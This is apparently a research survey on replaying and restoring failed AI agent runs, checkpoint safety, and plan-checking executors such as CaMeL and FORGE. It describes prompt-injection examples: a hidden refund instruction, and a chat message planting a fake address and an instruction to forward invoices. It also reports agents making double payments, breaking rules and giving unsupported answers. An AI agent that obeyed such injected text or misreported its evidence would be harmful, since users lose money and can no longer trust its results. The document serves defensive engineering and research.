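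Most of the replays also held very little fixed. In 71% of the failures, SymTrace reused only two or three recorded steps before going live. Its advantage over a full rerun grew when it could reuse more:

| Recorded steps reused | Advantage in a single attempt | Advantage in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.80 points | 6.82 points |
| 4–8 | 17.76 points | 18.69 points |
| 9 or more | 25.69 points | 27.08 points |

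Mistakes by the judging model account for a little of the gap. People checked 72 of its verdicts and found five clear errors, all missed reproductions.

An engineer could raise the figure to 100% by also feeding back the recorded mistake and everything after it. This would help her inspect the failure, but she couldn't test how the model responds to a repair, because no live model would be running.

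### Repaired or lucky

The same variation makes it hard to tell whether a repair works. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A failed run could likewise succeed by chance when rerun, even if the repair did nothing.

Suppose an agent has refunded the wrong order, and that it would get the refund right 30% of the time if it simply continued again from the step before. An engineer adds a useless sentence to the prompt and tries up to three times. Her chance of at least one success is

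1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

so if she treats 100 such failures this way, she will seem to have repaired about 66 of them. Comparing this with the original runs makes it look even better, because she picked runs that had all failed. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for supercomputer users, therefore recommends comparing a fix with an unchanged repeat and never with the original failures.

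To find out whether a repair works, she can replay the run to the same step 40 times. She leaves the agent alone in 20 of the replays and applies the repair in the other 20. What she wants to know is

effect = P(success with the repair) − P(success without it)

If 6 of the untouched runs and 15 of the repaired ones succeed, the estimated effect is 75% − 30% = 45 percentage points. If the repair had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear only about 1% of the time. If only 7 of the repaired runs succeed, she has no good reason to think the repair did anything.

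*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test how well models diagnose other agents' mistakes. The test covers 62 failures by small models in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads the failed run and replaces one action. The original agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the old one. When the experimenters picked a step at random and kept the old action, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the comparison, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have received credit for those successes. The highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others wasn't statistically significant.

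In one of the failed runs, an agent handling a claim for late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email. When a diagnosing model replaced it with a better one, the agent succeeded in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five with the original email. Another diagnosing model changed the refund one step earlier, from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three out of five with its original refund. These results make it doubtful that the new refund helped, but five runs are too few to be sure that it did harm.

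### One targeted change against three retries

Luan and colleagues also compared ways of repairing their 536 failures. Three methods restarted the task up to three times. One was a plain rerun, one asked the system to reflect on its failed answer, and one added general advice from a critic. The other methods replayed the run up to a single step, changed the instructions there, and let it continue once.

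| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after reflection | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

In the last method, fixed rules flag symptoms such as a repeated action, an ignored error or an answer that no tool result supports. A model then confirms or rejects each flag. SymTrace returns to the first step that is suspicious enough, gives the agent the evidence and asks it to reconsider.

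Part of the 20.15% could still be luck, since the study didn't resume any runs at the same suspicious step without advice. The low success rate at random steps suggests that luck explains little of it. But runs resumed at a random step or the last step got only a general instruction to check the work, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing a good step and how much came from specific advice.

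The plain reruns may also have been a weak baseline. The paper reports 1,021 model calls for them, but there would have been more than 1,500 attempts if every unrepaired case got all three tries. Either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended almost immediately. The targeted method used about 2.5 calls per failure.

Some answers were accepted even though nothing had been repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages the agents had retrieved didn't contain the weather data. A plain rerun of CrewAI produced the correct answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns. The other two methods produced answers stating that the rate couldn't be determined, which described the evidence more accurately but counted as failures.

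Reading the record can also reveal a fault outside the model. In another task, an agent had to add up refunds from an online shop, but its first tool call used a placeholder instead of the shop's address. It never saw an order, and answered 58.99 instead of 406.53. Advice to the model might have stopped it from making up a number, but it needed a working address to find the correct total.

### Who continues the run

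Testing a repair by continuing the run once at temperature zero gives a fairly repeatable result, but it can select the wrong repair if the agent normally runs at a higher temperature. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compared ways of choosing among several candidate repairs for failed runs. In simulated household tasks, choosing by a single temperature-zero continuation reduced the chance of success by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with choosing by five of the agent's ordinary runs. One reason, found in a simpler test world, is that the agent tends to repeat its own mistakes at temperature zero.

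A stronger model was an even worse substitute. When repairs for a 7-billion-parameter agent were tested on a 14-billion-parameter model, the smaller agent lost 25 points. The larger model could often recover without help, so its runs didn't show where the smaller one needed it. When the substitute was the same agent after one more round of training, the loss was 55 to 60 points. An engineer who updates the model between the failure and the repair may therefore be testing the repair on an agent that no longer has the problem.

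For one agent, choosing a repair by running the agent normally three times per candidate instead of five lost only two points. Random variation in the continuation is thus useful, because it shows how a repair will work under the conditions the deployed agent faces.

### Finding the step that decided the outcome

An engineer who doesn't yet have a repair can still look for the step that made the failure likely. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the harmful choice one step earlier, when it decided to pay.

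Shah's method keeps a failed run fixed up to one step, has the model choose that step again from the same context, and lets it make new choices from there. It does this many times for each step. The share of reruns that avoid a bad outcome measures how much the outcome could still change at that step. The method can also replace an action, a tool result, part of the conversation or the model itself.

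Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so a step can appear to have caused a failure it didn't cause. Suppose only step 2 of a three-step run matters, and it goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing step 2 reduces the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 30%. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect, but only because step 2 is then redrawn too. Redrawing step 3 has no effect. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a clear effect, here step 2, because the outcome is settled after that step.

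This rule is incomplete when two mistakes cause a failure together. In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time when redrawn. The rule would attribute the failure only to the later step. For these cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It considers every order in which the steps could be held to their recorded actions and averages how much a given step adds.

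| Steps fixed to the recorded mistakes | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Either one | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Fixing one step raises the chance by 21 points if the other is still free and by 70 points if the other is already fixed. The average is

(21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points

for each step, which together make up the full 91 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

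Shah validated the method only on artificial processes like this one, where the right answer is known. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show that the method works on long runs with real models, where many small choices may contribute to a failure. Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects. With such tools, resampling a refund decision a hundred times could refund the customer repeatedly.

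### Turning an old failure into a test

Once developers have repaired a failure, they want to know that later changes to the code don't undo the repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes the recorder used in the Acme example from the second section. Developers mark each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. The recorder stores the inputs and outputs at each marked place, and a later replay can reuse some of the recorded outputs while running new code at the other marked places.

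The Acme test is one of six, each based on a different incident. It feeds the recorded order to the current trading tool, and the repaired tool passes because it caps the dollar value of an order. The other five incidents include a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. Each test rejected the faulty version of its tool and accepted both the repaired version and one with harmless edits. A test that takes every output from the record can't distinguish a faulty tool from a repaired one, because it never runs the tool and always returns the old unsafe result.

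They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and checked whether the tests caught them. The tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 31 altered only details the tests don't check, such as a status label, and the other 110 made no difference for the recorded input. No missed change let the recorded unsafe action through, but some could let through a different one. For example, if someone raised a $2,000 cap to $20,000, the tool would still block the $190,000 sale and pass the test, but it would accept a mistaken order for $15,000.

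All six tests together take 3.6 milliseconds, so developers can run them after every change. However, Chawla and Koul used simulated models throughout, and each incident has only three steps. Chronicle also checks only how often the agent reaches each marked place, so it can miss a change in the order in which the agent reaches them.

Marking every place by hand is easy to get wrong. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) avoids this with a tool called agrepl, which puts a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records each request that passes through it and the response. During a replay, it answers from the record and blocks all outside connections. In 250 replays of five kinds of task, every replay matched its original, and the median time per step fell by 98.3% because the agent no longer waited for a model or website.

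*agrepl* describes such a replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true of the network responses, but the agent's own code does run again. If that code reads a local clock or file, the read doesn't go through the proxy, so the program could still behave differently.

Recorded responses become less useful when developers change the planner. A new prompt may lead the agent to look up the policy before it looks up the order, and a replay that returns stored results in their original sequence would then give it the wrong document. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) matches results to calls by their arguments, which allows harmless changes in sequence. But the record still has no result for a call that the original agent didn't make, and if the new agent cancels an order that the original agent left alone, the stored status of that order is no longer valid.

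### From one failure to the next request

Replay gives safety work a reliable way to examine a fault and try a repair on it. How much harm the repair prevents also depends on how often the agent gets into that situation:

P(failure by this route) = P(reaching this point) × P(failure from this point)

In the earlier example, the repair reduced the chance of failure from 70% to 25%. If one run in 100 reaches the point where the replay starts, failures by this route drop from 0.7% to 0.25% of all runs. If one run in five does, they drop from 14% to 5%. We can estimate the chance of failure from that point by replaying a single record, but not how often other runs reach it, because every replay starts there.

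A repair can also cause new failures. *AskALCF* describes a prompt change meant to stop its assistant from asking users unnecessary questions. After the change, the assistant more often failed to ask when it should have. Replaying only the conversations with too many questions would have shown the improvement but not the new failures.

A cap like the one in the Acme tool holds no matter how often the planner errs. But after changing the planner, developers need to run the new version on fresh requests and count the failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends using a limited release to real users to confirm any improvement seen in a simulation, because the simulation and the program that grades it may overlook the same problems.

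## State that a restored run leaves out

Replaying a run up to a chosen step is useful only if the rebuilt state matches the original. Engineers usually check this by comparing visible results such as printed output, files and database rows, but a program's next action can also depend on state that doesn't appear in any of them.

### Replaying 71 failed runs

AppWorld is a simulated collection of apps, including email, music and payments, which agents operate by writing Python code. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failures in an archive of 147 runs by the 2024 model GPT-4o. They did this without calling a model, so the agent's actions could not change.

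AppWorld itself still draws random numbers, for example when it issues a login token, a string of text that proves a user has logged in. Liu and Lu could not fully determine how the original software managed its random-number generator, so they replayed every run in two ways. One used the seed from the original settings, and the other also reset the generator to that seed before every step. They ran each replay twice and counted a match only if both attempts agreed with the archive.

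| What had to match | Runs matched with the seed alone (of 71) | Runs matched with a reset before every step (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict | 70 | 70 |

The verdict is AppWorld's own grade, with the number of tests passed and failed. One run did not finish within the time limit, so nobody knows whether its database would have matched.

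With the seed alone, the strict comparison rejected 29 runs. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was a different expiry time in a login token. When Liu and Lu let these 25 replays continue, 24 ended with the right database and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. So most rejections came from a difference that did not affect the recorded code, though a live agent might have reacted to the changed text.

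The other four printed the right text and got the right verdict, but their phone app held different text messages and password-reset codes. AppWorld's tests missed this because they check only what the task asked for. A failed run failing again is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the state is the same.

The choice of comparison also affects which runs are left to study. With the seed alone, the strict comparison accepted all 41 runs with at most one login, but only one of the 30 with more. It accepted none of the 20 runs that used several apps. An engineer who used the accepted replays to test a debugging tool would be testing it almost entirely on short runs in a single app. Liu and Lu did not measure whether this would change any tool's results.

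### The same call with different results

One run passed the strict comparison both ways after 65 steps and 1,365 requests to the apps. The two replays also had identical stored rows, but their random-number generators were at different positions.

The seed determines a list of numbers, and the position is how many of them the program has used. A program that has used 40 takes the 41st next, while one with the same seed that has used none takes the first.

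Liu and Lu made one more call in both replays, asking the music app to send a password-reset code to an email address. The arguments were identical, and both replays reported success with the same message, but they stored different codes. This happened in both repetitions. When Liu and Lu set the two generators to the same seed just before the call, the codes matched.

Either code would have worked, so this did no harm. The same two replays differed more seriously in their login tokens. The original run had logged in 20 times and, according to its log, received the same token each time. The replay that reset the generator did the same, but the replay with the seed alone received 20 different tokens. The program printed only the first token, so comparing the outputs didn't reveal the change.

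Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to add a playlist using the first token. In the replay with 20 tokens, logging out cancelled only the latest one, so the app added the playlist. In the replay with a single token, logging out cancelled it, so the app rejected the request. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so a database comparison cannot detect it. A tool that compares the full content of every call, such as SymTrace, might have rejected the replay earlier because the replay's requests contained the wrong tokens.

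### Identical snapshots that diverged

An engineer can resume a run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, instead of replaying old steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether a run resumed this way continues the same way as the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for evaluating agents, and replaced the model with a fixed program that always made the right next call and repeated any call that failed. The only randomness came from the tools, which failed 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

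The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the continuation still differed from the live run.

| How the state came about | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Replay of the earlier steps with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
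| Restored snapshot with the generator's position | 0 | 0 |

The environment drew a random number to decide whether each tool call failed, but the snapshot did not include the generator's position in its sequence. A restored run therefore started the sequence from the beginning, while the live run was already partway through it. Replaying the earlier steps avoided the problem because it drew the same numbers again, which moved the generator to the right position.

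The restored runs differed from the live ones about as often as they would have with an unrelated seed. At a failure rate of 5%, two unrelated runs get the same outcome on a given call with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Over seven calls, the chance of at least one difference is

1 − 0.905⁷ ≈ 50%

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's estimate, which allows for continuations of different lengths, is 45% at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. They measured 38% and 83%.

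A common way to check a snapshot is to restore it several times and compare the copies. The snapshots here would have passed that check, since five copies of each agreed with one another in all 24 states because they had all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by replay, exposed the error. Comparing fingerprints of the saved data would not have helped either, because a fingerprint cannot cover data that was never saved. The fingerprints did catch all 45 changes when Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately changed single fields.

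The final grade didn't change in any condition, because the program retried each call until it worked. A model might try something else after a failed call, which could matter more, but the experiment didn't test this.

An engineer needs to restore the generator's position to reconstruct a particular run. If she wants to estimate how often a repair works, as in the earlier comparison of 20 repaired and 20 untouched continuations, she needs new draws for each continuation. Otherwise she could test the repair against the same pattern of tool failures 20 times.

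A restore can also fail without warning. In a separate test on AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases already in memory. The program reported no error, and only a comparison of the contents revealed the problem. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks tool outputs, database values and fingerprints before it lets the model act. It still warns that a replay can diverge, for example when a command depends on the network.

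### Facts from different moments

Resuming from a checkpoint can be dangerous even when every saved value is restored correctly, because the outside world does not revert with it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a requirement called execution continuity, under which the facts, decisions, assumptions and outside effects that an agent carries through a recovery must all fit one valid, uninterrupted history.

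Suppose software saves a checkpoint at time t_c and restores it at a later time t_r. In slightly simplified notation, the agent resumes from

(s(t_c), ρ, W(t_r))

where s is the saved part of the agent's state, ρ is whatever the unsaved part now contains, and W is the outside world. In an uninterrupted run, all three belong to the same moment. After a restore they may never have existed together.

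Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this can go wrong.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits some of the agent's own state | The agent's notes still list a configuration file as checked, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation records that the tests passed, but the files date from before the repair |
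| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients for confidential documents includes someone who has left the company |
| A repeated step has a different result | A test of randomly chosen cases finds a fault the first time and misses it the second time |
| An outside effect has no record | The agent requests a second access credential while the first, now untracked, stays active |

The missing generator position is an example of omitted state.

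An unrecorded effect can lead to a double payment. Suppose a customer approves an invoice, and the agent's next step is to pay it and fetch a receipt. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, saves a checkpoint when a step is complete. If the payment goes through but the receipt doesn't arrive, the step remains incomplete, and the latest checkpoint still shows the invoice as approved but unpaid. When the agent resumes from that checkpoint, it pays again. Each saved value was correct when LangGraph stored it, but a run that pays twice on one approval is invalid.

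### How often the five failures occur

Wu and colleagues measured these failures by running 347 tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs) and restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. The table shows the share of runs with each failure.

| System | Main content of a checkpoint | Omitted state | Different moments | Outside change | Different repeat | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
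| LangGraph | Progress and messages | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Progress and task results | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Files and memory of a whole sandbox | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run programs. E2B saves the sandbox's files and memory together, which eliminated the two failures caused by the agent's own state but could not prevent the other three. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, so the two can easily end up at different points.

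Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch involving something that could change the task's result, whether or not it did damage, so these figures are not rates of harm. A repeat may also differ only because of the model's usual variation. The figures don't rank the systems by safety either, because the systems save checkpoints at different times. The researchers built attacks on 30 of the failures, assuming that the attacker could already influence the agent's instructions, and all 30 succeeded.

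Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks changed anything outside the test environment. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. When the software acted before saving, recovery failed in 90 cases, usually by repeating the action. When it saved before acting, recovery failed in 93, usually by skipping an action that had never happened. Changing the order mostly replaced repeated actions with skipped ones, as the earlier refund example would suggest.

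The saved states also contained 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the circumstances, such as "current state" and "now". "Now" alone appeared 222 times. If an agent notes on Monday that an offer is valid now and resumes on Friday, the note may no longer be true. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual date, version or name instead.

### Harm that requires a restore

An agent restored from an old checkpoint can repeat a payment it has already made. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a coding agent connected to a simulated bank. The agent made the same transfer twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without a checkpoint.

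The bank could detect duplicates by their reference numbers, but the restored agent made up a new number, so the bank accepted the second transfer as new. A more deterministic planner would have helped, because the bank would have recognised an exact copy of the first request. Deterministic inference alone might not have been enough, because if a program draws the reference number at random, its generator must also be reset to its earlier state. A simpler solution is for the executor to attach the same idempotency key to every attempt.

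Ten trials with one model are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the run must also stop between the payment and the next checkpoint. If one run in 10,000 stops there, and every restored agent then pays again, a company that makes a million such payments a year will make 100 of them twice. Starting over without any saved state can also cause harm, as when the travel agent booked flights to Japan although it already had a Whistler booking. Recovery is often worth having, but developers should count its failures as part of the agent's risk. Few researchers have studied these failures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

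### Saving more of the state

The most direct remedy is to save more state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and the memory of running programs together. If it restored only the files, a program might still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists.

Copying all of a program's memory and files at each step would be slow, and most of that data doesn't change. In one set of programming tasks, a typical step altered 12.2% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore puts an empty layer on top of the existing files and writes later changes there, so it can restore the old files by switching layers. For memory, it keeps a paused copy of the program and restores by starting a new copy from it. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B. Saving a checkpoint took about 11 milliseconds,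 but this didn't delay the agent because it was waiting for the model anyway.

Python normally keeps its random-number generator in the program's memory, so such a snapshot should preserve the generator's position, which was missing on AgentCE-Bench. But a program can also request random numbers from the operating system's kernel, which DeltaBox doesn't save. DeltaBox also doesn't undo changes outside the sandbox. If the agent has changed a remote database, Dong and colleagues leave the repair to the remote service.

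*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the restore to remote databases. Its software stores a row's old values before the agent changes it and then records which rows the change affected, all in the same database transaction as the change. To restore an earlier state, the software undoes the changes in reverse order. If the agent changes an order from "paid" to "shipped" and then to "returned", undoing the latest change first restores "shipped" and then "paid". The opposite order would leave the row at "shipped".

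When Planarian restores a run, it keeps the agent's conversation and adds a notice of the restore and the results of earlier attempts, so the agent can learn from them. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back in this way scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. On 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time.

The prototype can undo changes only in SQL databases, and it rejects any request it cannot reverse. It also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague corrects a customer's address after the agent has edited that row, restoring the old values could erase the correction. Other actions can't truly be reversed. A shop can ask for its money back after a mistaken payment, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

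### Records that survive the restore

When software can't undo an action, it can keep a record of the action that the restore doesn't change. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites a system called Crab that returns stored responses, so a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

This is harder if the restored agent words its request differently. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare each new request with the log of irreversible actions. If only a reference number or a time has changed, the software would return the old result. If the recipient has changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not built this system and acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be fooled by an attacker.

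A more formal method avoids that judgement. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. A record that the agent can't alter links the restored approval step to the existing approval, so the agent doesn't get a second one. The record also prevents the agent from paying the second supplier.

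Besides calls and approvals, the software must track which calls refer to the same action. Otherwise, a restored request to "approve purchase 42" could pass for a new purchase. An algorithm uses these links to list every way the task can still finish without breaking the rules. If a required result can't be reached safely, the algorithm rejects the restore and gives a proof that a computer can check. This works only if the task and its rules are specified correctly and every tool call goes through the software that keeps the record.

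### Permissions that are no longer valid

A checkpoint may also contain a permission that has since been revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that compares saved permissions with the current ones when it starts a new branch from a checkpoint. It removes any saved permissions that have expired or been revoked.

A permission can also change after the agent resumes, so a check at the start may not be enough. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which agents find another way to complete a task after a tool fails. Their software checks permissions again immediately before each sensitive action. In scripted tests, it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions. The protection covers only actions that pass through the check, and it works only if nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.

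If the customer never withdrew an approval, it can still pass a validity check after the agent has used it. To prevent a double payment, the service must also check whether the approval has already been used. In the *ACRFence* tests, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, which the restore could not change, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

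## Executors that check plans before acting

A service that refuses an approval it has already used protects the customer however often the agent asks. An executor can treat every plan in a similar way, testing it against a rule before acting and refusing it if it breaks the rule. Let C(p, s) be the checker's answer to plan p in state s, and let R(p, s) mean that carrying out p in s obeys the rule. The guarantee is

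for every plan p and every state s: if C(p, s) = allow, then R(p, s)

This formula doesn't include the model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's temperature, its training or what an attacker has told it. The guarantee covers only rules that an executor can obey by doing nothing, such as spending limits and other safety properties. It doesn't cover a rule like "every complaint gets an answer", which requires the executor to act. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a checker that refuses everything is safe but useless, so the share of tasks an agent still completes matters too.

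### Checking with code or with a model

Huk's *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* describes a trading agent handling 15.500 units of the cryptocurrency ether. In some countries this means fifteen and a half, but the agent reads it as 15,500 and places an order worth about $40 million. The executor rejects the order because it exceeds a $50,000 limit, a check that gives the same result however good the model's reasons sound, and notifies a human.

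A developer could instead ask a language model whether each action is safe. In *VerAct*, Nguyen compared this approach with a system in which a model proposes actions and a symbolic checker decides whether to allow them, using logic and arithmetic to apply explicit rules. The experiments covered 28,080 episodes and four models. With the symbolic checker, agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and never violated a constraint. Having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of this problem to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic mistakes.

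A medication limit shows how both can happen. Suppose a patient may have at most 4,000 mg of a painkiller in any 24 hours, and received 1,000 mg on Monday at 8 am, 1 pm, 6 pm and 11 pm. An agent proposes another 1,000 mg at time t. A symbolic checker allows it only if

1,000 + (sum of all doses given in the 24 hours before t) ≤ 4,000

At 7 am on Tuesday the total would be 5,000 mg, so the checker rejects the dose. At 9 am Monday's first dose no longer counts, so the total would be exactly 4,000 mg and the checker allows it. A model that restarts its count on Tuesday would allow the dose at 7 am.

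Nguyen also had models write the guardrail code, but that code achieved only 15.4%. It can run as deterministically as VerAct's checker, so the difference probably lies in what the code checks. The gap was smaller in *SafeRun*, which plans training for runners. Its deterministic solver achieved a safety score of 100%, compared with an average of 97.6% for CodeAct, a method in which the model acts by writing code.

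*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break rules that appear only in their instructions. In simulated airline customer service, GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. Across all the tests, including some with users who tried to manipulate the agent, the figure ranged from 20% to 78%. When code enforced the same rules, the figure was zero by design, because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule.

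Most of these checks are simple. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for airline, in-car and medical-records agents and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only basic measures, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. In one of the benchmarks, an agent could cancel a flight that had already taken off because the cancellation tool didn't enforce the rule against doing so.

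### CaMeL and the message to Bob

Limits on amounts don't help much when an attacker is trying to control the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system designed to keep such text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and gives a short example plan, which we can follow with an attacker added.

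A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him the meeting is at 3 pm. A model called the privileged model sees this request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address from the messages, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An interpreter then runs the program. It reads the channel, where an attacker has posted a new address for Bob and an instruction to forward all invoices. The interpreter tags the messages with their source and who may read them. For the second step, it passes them to a quarantined model, which can return text but has no tools. The instruction to forward invoices has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one.

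The quarantined model may still return the false address as Bob's, but the address inherits the tag of the messages it came from. Before the interpreter sends anything, it calls a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. If the policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, it blocks the call. Another policy could use the tags to keep a private document from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

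The privileged model may write a different program each time, but the interpreter applies the same policies to every program. A program may contain branches, so the chat messages can influence which of the planned steps run, but they can't add new steps.

This policy would also block the message if nobody had attacked the channel and the address really were Bob's. To get it sent, the user would have to supply the address or the developer would have to weaken the rule. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

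### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches it, so the agent may carry out every other step before CaMeL detects that the last one is forbidden. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the orders in which the steps could occur, and a program called a model checker exhaustively searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule.

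One of their rules concerns an agent that responds to computer break-ins. It may disconnect a machine from the network only with approval:

always (disconnect ⇒ approval requested earlier)

If some path reaches the disconnection without that request, the model checker returns the path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. When a program contains a loop, CaMeLoT accounts for any number of repetitions. This can make it reject a safe plan, but it won't miss a violation if the loop runs longer than expected.

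Checking in advance also lets an executor require an action. Another rule requires an agent that opens an incident ticket to eventually close or escalate it. A checker that sees only the current call can't tell whether the agent will later do either, but CaMeLoT can reject a program that includes neither step. CaMeLoT can't ensure that the ticket system will be working when the agent tries to close or escalate the ticket.

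Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for the break-in agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeL's own checks are still necessary because some facts, such as who can currently read a file, aren't known until the program runs.

### The cost depends on the rule

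Checks reduce the number of completed tasks in some tests and increase it in others. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues found both effects with a single program, FORGE. FORGE records which events could have influenced each action and checks every proposed action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language. The table combines their results with those of CaMeL, Progent (a rule-based system), and Hong and colleagues' checks. The models differ between rows, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

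| Checks | Test | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| FORGE, strict rules | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, finer rules | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE | Airline service | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Retail service | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Hong and colleagues | Airline service (GPT-5) | 68% | 70% |
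| Hong and colleagues | In-car assistant | 59% | 72% |
| Hong and colleagues | Medical records | 59% | 67% |

In the service tests, a correct solution has to obey the company's rules. When a checker blocks a forbidden cancellation and returns the reason, the agent can still look for a permitted solution. In the airline test, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 task-model combinations. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, enough to account for the whole improvement. The checker in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* is mainly meant to provide this kind of feedback, giving a reason for each refusal so that the model can repair its plan.

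Many AgentDojo tasks, by contrast, require the agent to act on untrusted text, which also carries the attacks. FORGE's strict rules forbid consequential actions once the agent has read such text. The finer rules check whether the user requested this kind of action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs without FORGE, 0.6% with the strict rules and 0.9% with the finer ones. Although the same software enforced both sets of rules, the agent completed 29 percentage points more tasks under the finer rules, with almost the same protection.

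### What the guarantee rests on

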